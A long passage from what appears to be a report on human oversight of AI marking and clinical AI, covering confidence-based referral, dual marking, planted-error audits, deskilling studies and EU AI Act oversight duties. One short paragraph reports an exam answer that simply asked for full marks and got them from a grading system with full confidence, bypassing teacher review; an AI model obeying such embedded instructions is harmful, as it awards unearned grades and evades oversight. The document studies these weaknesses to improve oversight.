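If a warning is good enough, a school might let it decide which answers a teacher sees at all. This is selective review. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), in *CHiLLER*, describe a system that does this for short exam answers at Stockholm University. It calculates a score, ℓ, for each mark an answer could receive, and converts the scores into probabilities:

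probability of mark *y* = exp(ℓ(*y*)/*T*) ÷ sum of exp(ℓ(*y*′)/*T*) over all possible marks *y*′

The system awards the most probable mark and uses that mark's probability as its measure of confidence. Raising a setting called the temperature, *T*, spreads the probability more evenly across the marks, which lowers the confidence without changing which mark is awarded. Raikote and colleagues set *T* using answers a teacher had already marked, so that the confidence would match how often the system was right. Answers with a confidence below 50% go to a teacher.

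The test used 180 answers from a master's course in data mining. The system was wrong by two marks or more on 12 of them. It sent 29 answers (16.1%) to the teacher, including 9 of the 12. The table compares this with sending the teacher a random sample of the same size.

| Confidence needed to skip review | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Expected in a random sample of that size | Large errors nobody reviews |
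|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 19 | 8 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 29 | 9 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 60% | 53 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 |

The teacher would have to review 135 randomly chosen answers to expect to find nine large errors. Selective review is therefore much more efficient, but the test included only 12 large errors, so the true share that selective review catches could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%.

No one checks the other 151 answers, which keep the system's mark. Going by the published percentages, 27 of those marks differed from the teacher's, 24 of them by one mark. Counting errors of any size, the system sent the teacher only 19 of its 46 mistakes. One mark may not matter much on a single question, but losing a mark on several questions can decide a student's grade.

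Sending an error to a teacher also doesn't guarantee that she will correct it. Raikote and colleagues replayed an exam that a teacher had already marked, so they could count how many errors would have reached her but not how many she would have caught. The teacher sees the system's proposed mark on each referred answer and the words that most influenced it, and either could anchor her. The Greek teachers removed only about half of a planted error. If she similarly corrected only half of the large errors that reached her, four or five of the 12 would be fixed. Hiding the proposed mark until she has entered her own would be an easy precaution, particularly since the proposed mark matched the teacher's on only about a third of the referred answers.

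The saving in work was also smaller than the 16.1% referral rate suggests. The system had learned from 657 teacher-marked answers to the same exam, and the researchers used another 139 to set the temperature. Including the 29 referrals, a teacher would have marked 825 of the exam's 976 answers, which saves about 15% of the work. The same preparation could save a larger share in a much larger class. But the school can't skip this preparation, because a temperature based on earlier years' exams made the system overconfident.

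Students might also learn to avoid review. Raikote and colleagues gave a poorly adapted version of the system an answer that simply asked for full marks. It awarded full marks with maximum confidence, so such an answer would never reach a teacher.

A school can guard against confident errors by also checking a random sample of the marks that skipped review. This won't catch many of them, since a sample of 15 from the 151 would have had only a 27% chance of including any of the three large errors. But over a year, it would show how often the confident marks are wrong, which the system's own confidence can't. It could also expose a pattern, such as low marks for students writing in a second language. Williamson cites research suggesting that the public tolerates random marking errors more readily than systematic ones, since bias undermines the reason for having exams.

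Medicine has similar designs. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system that rules out disease on some prostate MRI scans and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. Staff should also refer any scan that is poor in quality or doesn't seem to fit the AI's answer. These referrals matter because the system won't send a scan to a radiologist if it misses disease but is confident in its answer. Staff can catch such errors only if somebody still looks at the scans the AI has cleared.

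### Two independent marks

Parallel review catches errors that make the person and the AI disagree. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong on about 10 cases and disagree on about 180. If a second expert settles the disagreements correctly, about 10 errors remain. But if the two tend to find the same cases difficult and are both wrong on 50, they will disagree on 100, and 50 errors will go unnoticed.

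This is good protection, but it takes 1,000 human judgements plus another 100 to 180 to settle disagreements, which is more work than not using the AI. Parallel review saves labour only where two people used to judge every case, as in Swedish breast screening. Exam boards in England don't usually have two examiners mark every school exam script. Williamson explains that they don't consider it feasible in the short time available, so a second examiner usually sees a script only for a quality check or after a challenge to the result.

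She suggests that AI could help with those quality checks. An examiner would mark as usual without seeing any AI output, so the AI's mark couldn't anchor the examiner's own. Software would then flag marks that looked wrong for a second examiner to check. But the models that OpRaise tested marked the best essays too low, so they would tend to flag correct marks for those essays and miss marks that were too low.

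### How much time can review take?

Williamson describes the main difficulty as adding human review without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive. British colleges and universities have faced this difficulty. Jisc, which supports technology in further and higher education, began a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback in 2025, and Knowledgespeak reports that 38 institutions took part. Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to oversee any AI marking.

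In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Tom Moule describes two problems that can arise when educators review AI feedback on essays. They could let the AI's comments steer their judgement, or glance at the essay and the feedback and click "next". He attributes the second problem to the reason for adopting the tools, not to laziness. Institutions wanted to reduce workload, so staff reasonably expected to be able to trust the output, and there was little point in using AI if they had to check everything thoroughly.

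AI-written comments save a teacher only a little time if she still reviews each essay properly. Suppose she spends six minutes reading and judging an essay and four minutes writing comments, so thirty essays take her five hours. If the AI writes the comments and she needs two minutes to check and correct them, she finishes in four hours. If she finishes in half an hour, she has spent one minute on each essay and can't have read it. Almost all of the large savings come from cutting the reading, which a proper review requires.

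Moule prefers what he calls dual marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. She then gives the AI her notes on both the work and the feedback, and it writes a second draft. She focuses on how well the work succeeds overall, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes detailed comments. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* also recommends parallel marking, based on what pilot participants reported. The pilot's published findings don't include the share of errors caught, so it is still unknown whether dual marking leads to fewer errors.

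This division of work seems better suited to feedback than to marks, because the AI models applied the criteria badly on psychology essays. Moule also appears to see quality as its main benefit. He told Times Higher Education (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026) that AI may let academics "do more with the same", giving richer and faster feedback for the same effort. That is a reasonable aim, but it will not help a university that bought the software to reduce staff hours.

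Graide, one of the pilot's tools, makes checking easier by suggesting comments the educator has already written. It finds them by matching a student's work to similar work she has commented on, without using a large language model. She only has to decide whether an earlier comment also fits this student, which is quicker than judging a new paragraph of fluent text. But if she misunderstood something in the first few scripts, Graide may repeat the mistake, and she is the person least likely to notice it.

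### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Neely's proposal to mix known errors into reviewers' ordinary work would let a hospital or school test how well any of these designs works. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, it takes 5,000 outputs to reach 100, so most organisations would have to pool results from a whole department. Pooling is probably also fairer to staff, since it tests the arrangement rather than individual reviewers.

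The errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because reviewers can catch some kinds of error far more often than others, as the doctors in the discharge trial did. Past corrections and complaints are a good source of realistic examples, but they leave out kinds of error nobody has noticed yet.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people search less carefully when they almost never find anything. Qazi and colleagues used them only to measure physicians, so their trials didn't test whether this works. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also start changing correct answers, so an organisation should count false corrections as well as the errors reviewers catch.

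### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, researchers at Duke and at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. They argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them, and can intervene in practice. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* lists nearly the same conditions but replaces time with "cognitive space". The change is useful because a doctor may have five minutes to assess a result but still be thinking about the last patient.

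The table applies the four conditions to designs described above. The assessments are interpretations of how each design works and don't come from the researchers who tested it.

| Design | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, heart sounds | Misleading: 96% accuracy stated, 0% by the end | Yes, with unlimited replays | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic light | Yes, for each case, if the other models are right | Yes, in an experiment | Yes | Yes |
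| CHiLLER | Yes, for referred answers | More for each answer, because there are fewer | Yes | Only for referred answers |
| Dual marking | Yes, of the student's work | Yes, but it uses up much of the saving | Yes | Yes |

The heart-sound experiment shows why reviewers need current knowledge of the AI. The physicians had time, authority and an easy way to overrule it, but most didn't notice that it had stopped working, because what they knew about it was no longer true. A training course or benchmark score can't keep that knowledge current for long, so somebody has to continually measure the AI's performance and tell reviewers when it changes.

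The authority to overrule an AI is also harder to use in practice than in experiments, where participants can reject its answer without consequences for themselves. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid and concludes that a cyst is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. She can overrule the tool, but she then has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure, but she has much less to explain.

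None of the designs in the table changes those incentives. A hospital could make the two choices more equal by also asking for a short explanation when a doctor accepts an AI result that conflicts with her own first assessment. The hospital would need a record of that assessment, which is another reason to have her write it down before she sees the AI's answer.

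## Do the corrections improve the system, and do reviewers keep their skill?

Many hospitals seem to have no organised way of using doctors' corrections to improve their AI systems. Corrections are also less reliable evidence than they seem, because the AI has often influenced the reviewer. It is still uncertain whether reviewers lose skill while working with AI, and most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy.

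### Where a correction can go

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge document and expands "MS" as "multiple sclerosis". The doctor changes it to "mitral stenosis" and signs. If the hospital saves only the signed document, nobody else will find out that the model was wrong. With both versions, an analyst can compare them, notice that most mistakes like this come from the heart clinic, and instruct the model to leave abbreviations as they are. The analyst should test the new instruction on old notes first, since it may also leave families with abbreviations they can't understand.

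The table lists the main routes by which a correction can have a wider effect.

| Route | What it offers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit log | The difference between the draft and the final text | Both versions, and someone who can tell a corrected error from a change of style |
| Override reason | Why the reviewer disagreed | A form that takes seconds to fill in |
| Incident report | Serious failures, including ones the reviewer missed | Someone who knows AI was involved, and a recipient who can act |
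| Local audit | How often approved outputs are wrong | Experts with time to judge cases for themselves |
| New prompt or threshold | A quick change in how the system behaves | Old cases to test it on, and a way to undo it |
| Retraining | A change in the model itself | Many reliable examples, and usually the vendor's help |

A threshold is the score at which a system raises an alert or refers a case to a person. Changing it requires no retraining, but lowering it to catch more errors also produces more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat every model update as a formal change, with a version number, test criteria set in advance, a recorded approval and a way to restore the old version. It also advises them to track results for each hospital, device and patient group, because a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one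 of them.

Incident reports depend on people knowing that an AI was involved. The health policy centre Duke-Margolis (2026) points out that patients often can't see the AI tools a hospital uses, which makes it harder for them to report a failure. Students and teachers may find it easier to report a problem when a score looks wrong. In Massachusetts, one teacher's report eventually reached the testing contractor.

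*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between an AI coach and people in therapy, advises therapists to ask what happens when a reviewer finds a problem. Signs of a working system include changes to thresholds and to how the AI responds, and growing agreement between automated and human evaluation. Without such changes, the reviewers' work is not improving the AI.

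### After the software goes live

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. In response, the review offers a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

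Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, which is more than the finding shows. A hospital may monitor a tool without publishing anything about it, and researchers often write up a project before the tool has been used for long. His short summary also omits how the reviewers chose the 12 studies.

Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* reviewed two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the tools went live, preparations for procurement and data protection were relatively complete, but monitoring plans and rules for when to stop using the tools were among the weaker areas. Staff also had no clear way to raise a disagreement between a clinician and the AI. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, although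 changes in patients, laboratory equipment or record-keeping can make them less accurate.

Approval by a regulator doesn't make up for this. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For most devices, then, a hospital that doesn't monitor its own results has little to go on. (The section on healthcare law covers legal duties to monitor.)

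Some organisations monitor their tools, as Penda Health did with its red alerts. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside a patient record system. The agent's operators combined live clinician feedback with controlled experiments, scoring against set criteria, and technical monitoring. The paper contrasts this approach with research on software that drafts clinical notes. One such project followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 appointments and measured time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate.

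A hospital that collects the right figures must still decide when to act on them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this as an open research question. A threshold for action is hard to set when doctors learn whether a diagnosis was right only months later, or never.

### What a model would learn from its reviewers

Retraining a model on every override as if it were a correct answer is most likely to preserve the errors that reviewers are worst at catching. In the trial of discharge documents, doctors removed most of the invented additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A model trained on the signed documents would learn to stop inventing symptoms, but it would also learn to guess at the meaning of abbreviations such as "MS", because doctors had signed off on many wrong guesses.

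Most software also counts an unchanged draft as accepted, even if the reviewer never read it. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in intensive care, proposes that clinicians should be able to confirm, reject or qualify each output, and that hospitals should keep the responses as monitoring data. This would distinguish agreement from a lack of response, although a doctor in a hurry could still click "confirm" without reading the output.

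Corrections also reflect personal habits. In the pilot of AI-drafted notes, one physician changed almost nothing and another rewrote most of the text, so a model trained on everyone's edits would mostly learn the second physician's preferences. The Brazilian teachers who used Tutoria tended to shorten comments and cut explanations. A model trained on their edits would probably explain less, which would suit busy teachers but might not help students.

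Corrections can still be useful. Suppose an AI marks excellent essays 12 points too low and teachers remove half of the error, roughly as the Greek teachers did. If retraining on the corrected marks worked perfectly, the error would fall to six points, and to three after another round. But few teachers would notice a mark that was three points too low, so they would start to approve such marks, and the remaining error would become part of the standard.

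Doctors can also influence the AI. The AI that Everett and colleagues tested tended to repeat the doctor's answers when it received them first, so a hospital that treated this agreement as confirmation would count the doctor's opinion twice.

The best corrective is a set of human judgements that the AI couldn't have influenced. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* describes silent deployment, in which a tool runs on live patient records but clinicians can't see its output. This is meant to test the tool before anyone relies on it, but it also records what clinicians decide on their own. After launch, a hospital could keep collecting these independent judgements by hiding the AI's answer in a small random share of cases. The growing agreement that *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* recommends looking for would also mean more if the human evaluators hadn't seen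 the automated verdict.

### Two clinics with the same override rate

Many organisations track the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. The table shows two imaginary clinics where reviewers change 5% of the AI's outputs.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 50 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 45 | 40 |
| Right outputs that reviewers spoil | 5 | 10 |
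| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 170 |

Suppose Clinic A has a good AI and attentive reviewers who catch 90% of its errors, while Clinic B has a poor AI and reviewers who catch 20%. Both clinics could have the same override rate, so a manager who saw only that rate couldn't tell them apart.

An expert could tell the two clinics apart by judging 50 approved outputs from each without seeing the AI's answers. She could expect to find about eight errors in clinic B and probably none in clinic A. A clinic that already reviews 1,000 outputs should have time to check 50 more.

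A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 5% to 2%, the AI may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped checking, or they may have become less able to recognise errors. In the last case, the loss of skill would appear on a dashboard as better agreement with the AI.

### Doctors who write the marking criteria

Professional feedback can also reach a model through a test that doctors write in advance. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should contain, and developers can score any model's replies against them. For a message about a vomiting child, a criterion might require the model to ask whether the child is still urinating.

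Grading replies against written criteria avoids some of the problems with overrides. The criteria can list what a reply must include, so a model loses marks for an omission that a doctor editing a fluent draft might miss. Developers can also reuse the criteria on each new model without asking the physicians to read everything again.

Leading models had doubled their average score on HealthBench within a year, but their scores dropped by about a third when the test counted their worst performance. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Those results are from 2025 and newer models may do better, but a hospital should still want to know about the worst replies as well as the typical ones.

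A high HealthBench score doesn't show how well a model will work in a particular hospital. The hospital's software might pass the model a summary that leaves out the patient's allergies, or the model might recommend a scan that the nearest clinic doesn't have. HealthBench also tests the model without the doctor who is supposed to check its drafts, so it can't measure how many errors she would catch. And once the hospital changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model, the old score is for a different system. A hospital could address some of these problems by having its clinicians write criteria for its own cases and repeating the test after every change.

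### Do doctors get worse when the AI is off?

All of these checks depend on clinicians who can still judge a case without help. Losing that ability after long reliance on AI is called deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did more than any other study to raise concern about it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software was on or off depending on the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations done without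 AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the previous rate. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

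The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the study had no data on inspection times. The waiting-list patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

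In randomised trials, this kind of AI has raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points on average, yet these doctors found adenomas less often with it than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse without it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered detection both with and without the AI, which is a reason to take these explanations seriously.

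Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues use this argument to dismiss the possibility that the doctors' skills had changed for reasons unrelated to AI. If the fall was real, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, waiting for a marker that never appeared. A letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov in the same journal cites eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel wall when AI was helping. Attention is probably easier to restore than lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

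Most of the extra adenomas that doctors missed seem to have been less dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

### Replies and later studies

In another reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" describes the result better than deskilling. When software reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may pay more attention to other work, such as inspecting hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so it can't show that reallocation took place. In their answer, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating"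 and say better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no deskilling over three years. One hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms, and the researchers compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even when working without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. The editorial also wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

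The Japanese study ran much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single hospital and its team included developers of the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter from February 2026, reports that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than doctors using it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter little. But an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, so it is also possible that more patients with cancer happened to go to the rooms without AI.

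*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reported in June on a much larger American study, which covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. AI raised adenoma detection whether the doctors were strong or weak to begin with. That is good evidence for using the software, but a doctor can do better with AI even as their skill without it declines.

The evidence for deskilling is therefore weaker than headlines about the Polish study suggested, but hospitals still have reason to check for it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues recommend adapting a practice from aviation, where pilots fly manually on some routine flights to keep their skills. Doctors would handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and their results would be a baseline for judging both the doctors and the software. Van de Sande and colleagues also want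 hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately.

Such audits would have to pool results from many doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's rate, a hospital would need about 800 of her examinations from before the change and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 examinations each in the first period. If the AI works, practice without it also means that some patients will leave with an adenoma that the software would have marked. Recorded examinations or simulators avoid this, though a doctor who knows she is being tested may concentrate harder than usual.

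Ong and colleagues worry more about young doctors, who may never learn a skill if AI has always done the task for them, a problem they call "never skilling". They suggest limiting trainees' access to AI until the trainees reach basic competence. The Polish study included no trainees, so it provides no evidence about this group.

### Teachers

The studies of teachers described earlier do not show whether using AI erodes teachers' skills. In the Greek experiment, each teacher gave only one mark, and the Tutoria data show what teachers did with AI drafts, not how well they would have written comments without them. To measure deskilling, researchers could ask teachers to mark a set of essays without AI before their school adopts it and a comparable set a year later. Senior examiners would need to agree the right marks beforehand. Teachers at schools without AI should mark both sets too, to provide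 the comparison that the Polish study lacked.

The risk probably depends on which part of the work a teacher gives up. In Singapore, Ghazali still practises both commenting and grading because he does some of each without Markly. A new teacher who started with Markly's comments and suggested grades might get little practice at either.

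## What does the law require of human oversight in education?

Most rules on AI in education require a person to be involved in a decision, or to be able to step in, without requiring that person to catch the AI's mistakes. The EU has the most detailed rules, but the main ones for education don't apply until December 2027. England's exams regulator doesn't let AI be the only marker of national qualifications. In the United States, states mostly decide how many test answers people should score.

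### Which uses in education count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act places strict duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk based on their purpose. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, quotes the four educational uses the Act lists as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

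The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, include marking on the high-risk list only if it is summative, meaning that it counts towards a grade or qualification. Formative feedback, such as LearnLM's chats about mathematics or the comments teachers send through Tutoria, would normally not be on the list. Software that proposes marks for coursework would be, as would a learning assistant that mostly gives feedback if teachers also use its reports to decide end-of-year grades.

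A company can't avoid the duties by promising that a teacher will check everything. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't change the classification. However, as long as the system doesn't profile people, the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, searches for patterns in past human decisions, and preparation for an assessment.

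The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of exempt AI, including software that averages a student's grades and a tool that detects when a teacher's marking has suddenly become harsher. Several of these exemptions apply to AI used after a person has made a judgement, when it can no longer anchor that judgement.

One example is harder to defend. An invigilator watching an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI to confirm or deny it. The AI analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats the AI as improving a human activity that was already complete. But the invigilator had only a suspicion, and a report that supports it will probably strengthen it, whether or not the student cheated.

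The Commission also leaves out software that checks homework for plagiarism, because such software doesn't monitor students during a test. Its examples don't mention detectors of AI-written essays, but the same reasoning would probably exclude them. If so, the Act's oversight duties would not cover the kind of software that led to thousands of accusations at Australian Catholic University, even if a European university used it.

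Except for medical or safety reasons, the Act bans AI that infers students' emotions in schools and universities, even if a teacher checks the results.

Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of the company that made it. A school that used a general-purpose chatbot to propose final grades could therefore be responsible for technical documentation and risk management that it has no means to provide.

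### What Article 14 asks of the software

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight, and it applies mostly to providers, the companies that develop these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

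Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A teacher using an essay marker like the ones OpRaise tested, for example, would need to know that it tends to mark excellent essays about 12 points too low. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't show this, and it can also go out of date, as it did for the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

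**Remain aware of automation bias (clause b).** The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but requires only that overseers stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed recommendations misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, since automation bias also depends on the setting in which people work. For example, a provider that adds an on-screen warning still can't stop a school from giving a teacher 200 essays to check in an evening.

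The person overseeing the system must be able to **interpret its output correctly** (clause c). A marking system might show a confidence score for each mark, or the words that most influenced it. As with explanations for doctors, this information helps only if the teacher can judge it.

Clause (d) requires that the overseer be free to disregard, override or reverse the AI's output in any particular situation. Software can meet this requirement by letting the teacher edit the AI's mark. But she may still find it easier to accept the mark than to justify changing it.

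Under clause (e), a person must be able to intervene in the system or stop it, using a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt safely. This matters most for software that monitors live exams, where a safe halt would presumably let students finish the test. With essay marking, a school can usually hold back the results instead.

All five clauses describe what an overseer must be able to do, but none requires her to read an essay before she approves its mark. Article 14 does require people to verify an output in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The EU's lawmakers did not write a similar rule for exam grades, even one requiring only a single person to check.

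### What schools and universities must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses a system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, and some of these come closer to the conditions for effective review. A school using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

That list doesn't mention time, which van de Sande and colleagues consider one of the four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients. "Support" could well include time. A school that gives teachers only a minute for each essay would be breaking the law if a regulator or court reads the word that way, but might comply if support means only a helpdesk and a manual.

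Deployers must also monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short in education, where a pattern of low marks for one group of students might become visible only when a second year's results arrive.

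A school has to tell students when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. They can ask what part the AI played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right covers decisions in which a person took part, and that the deployer has to give the explanation, not the company that sold the software.

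This may be more useful to a student disputing a grade than anything in Article 14. A university that properly explained the AI's part would have to say whether the lecturer marked the essay herself or started from the AI's mark.

### The duties start in December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

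| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including the four in education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Some marking software may be exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so a private college could buy the same unchanged software in 2029 and still not have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include those made for most state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Marking tools built on language models change often, and it isn't yet clear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change. It probably should, since a new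 model can make different mistakes.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones. A student who asked for an explanation today would probably be told to wait until December 2027.

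The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all kinds of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The AI Act therefore requires little training for a teacher who checks marks given by AI until the high-risk duties take effect.

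### When does a score count as the decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent, but the person must still have safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

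Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a school cannot avoid the article just by having someone click "approve". The authorities expect meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A teacher who approves a final grade without opening the essay would not meet this standard. The authorities also give university admission as an example of a decision with significant effects.

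The EU's Court of Justice made a related ruling in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sold banks scores that estimated how likely people were to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, and here a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the bank responsible for the decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would deny making a decision.

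The ruling could matter for education wherever a school buys scores from a company. If a university pays a firm to score applicants and rejects nearly everyone who scores below 40, the score may already be the decision under the court's reasoning, even though an admissions officer signs each rejection. The same might be true of AI marks that teachers almost always approve.

But a high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a teacher might approve nearly every mark after reading the essays and finding that the AI was usually right. A court would have to ask how she reached her decisions. The SCHUFA case concerned loans, and the Court of Justice has not yet applied the ruling to exam marks.

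The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rule on automated decisions in Britain's version of the GDPR. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also made it easier to take many such decisions lawfully, provided that people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm shows why the word "meaningful" is needed. In a statement that August, the UK's Information Commissioner said Ofqual's position was that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board officers were involved. Teachers had ranked their students, but they couldn't change the grades the algorithm produced. The government dropped those grades within days, so no court had to decide whether that kind of involvement was enough.

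### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

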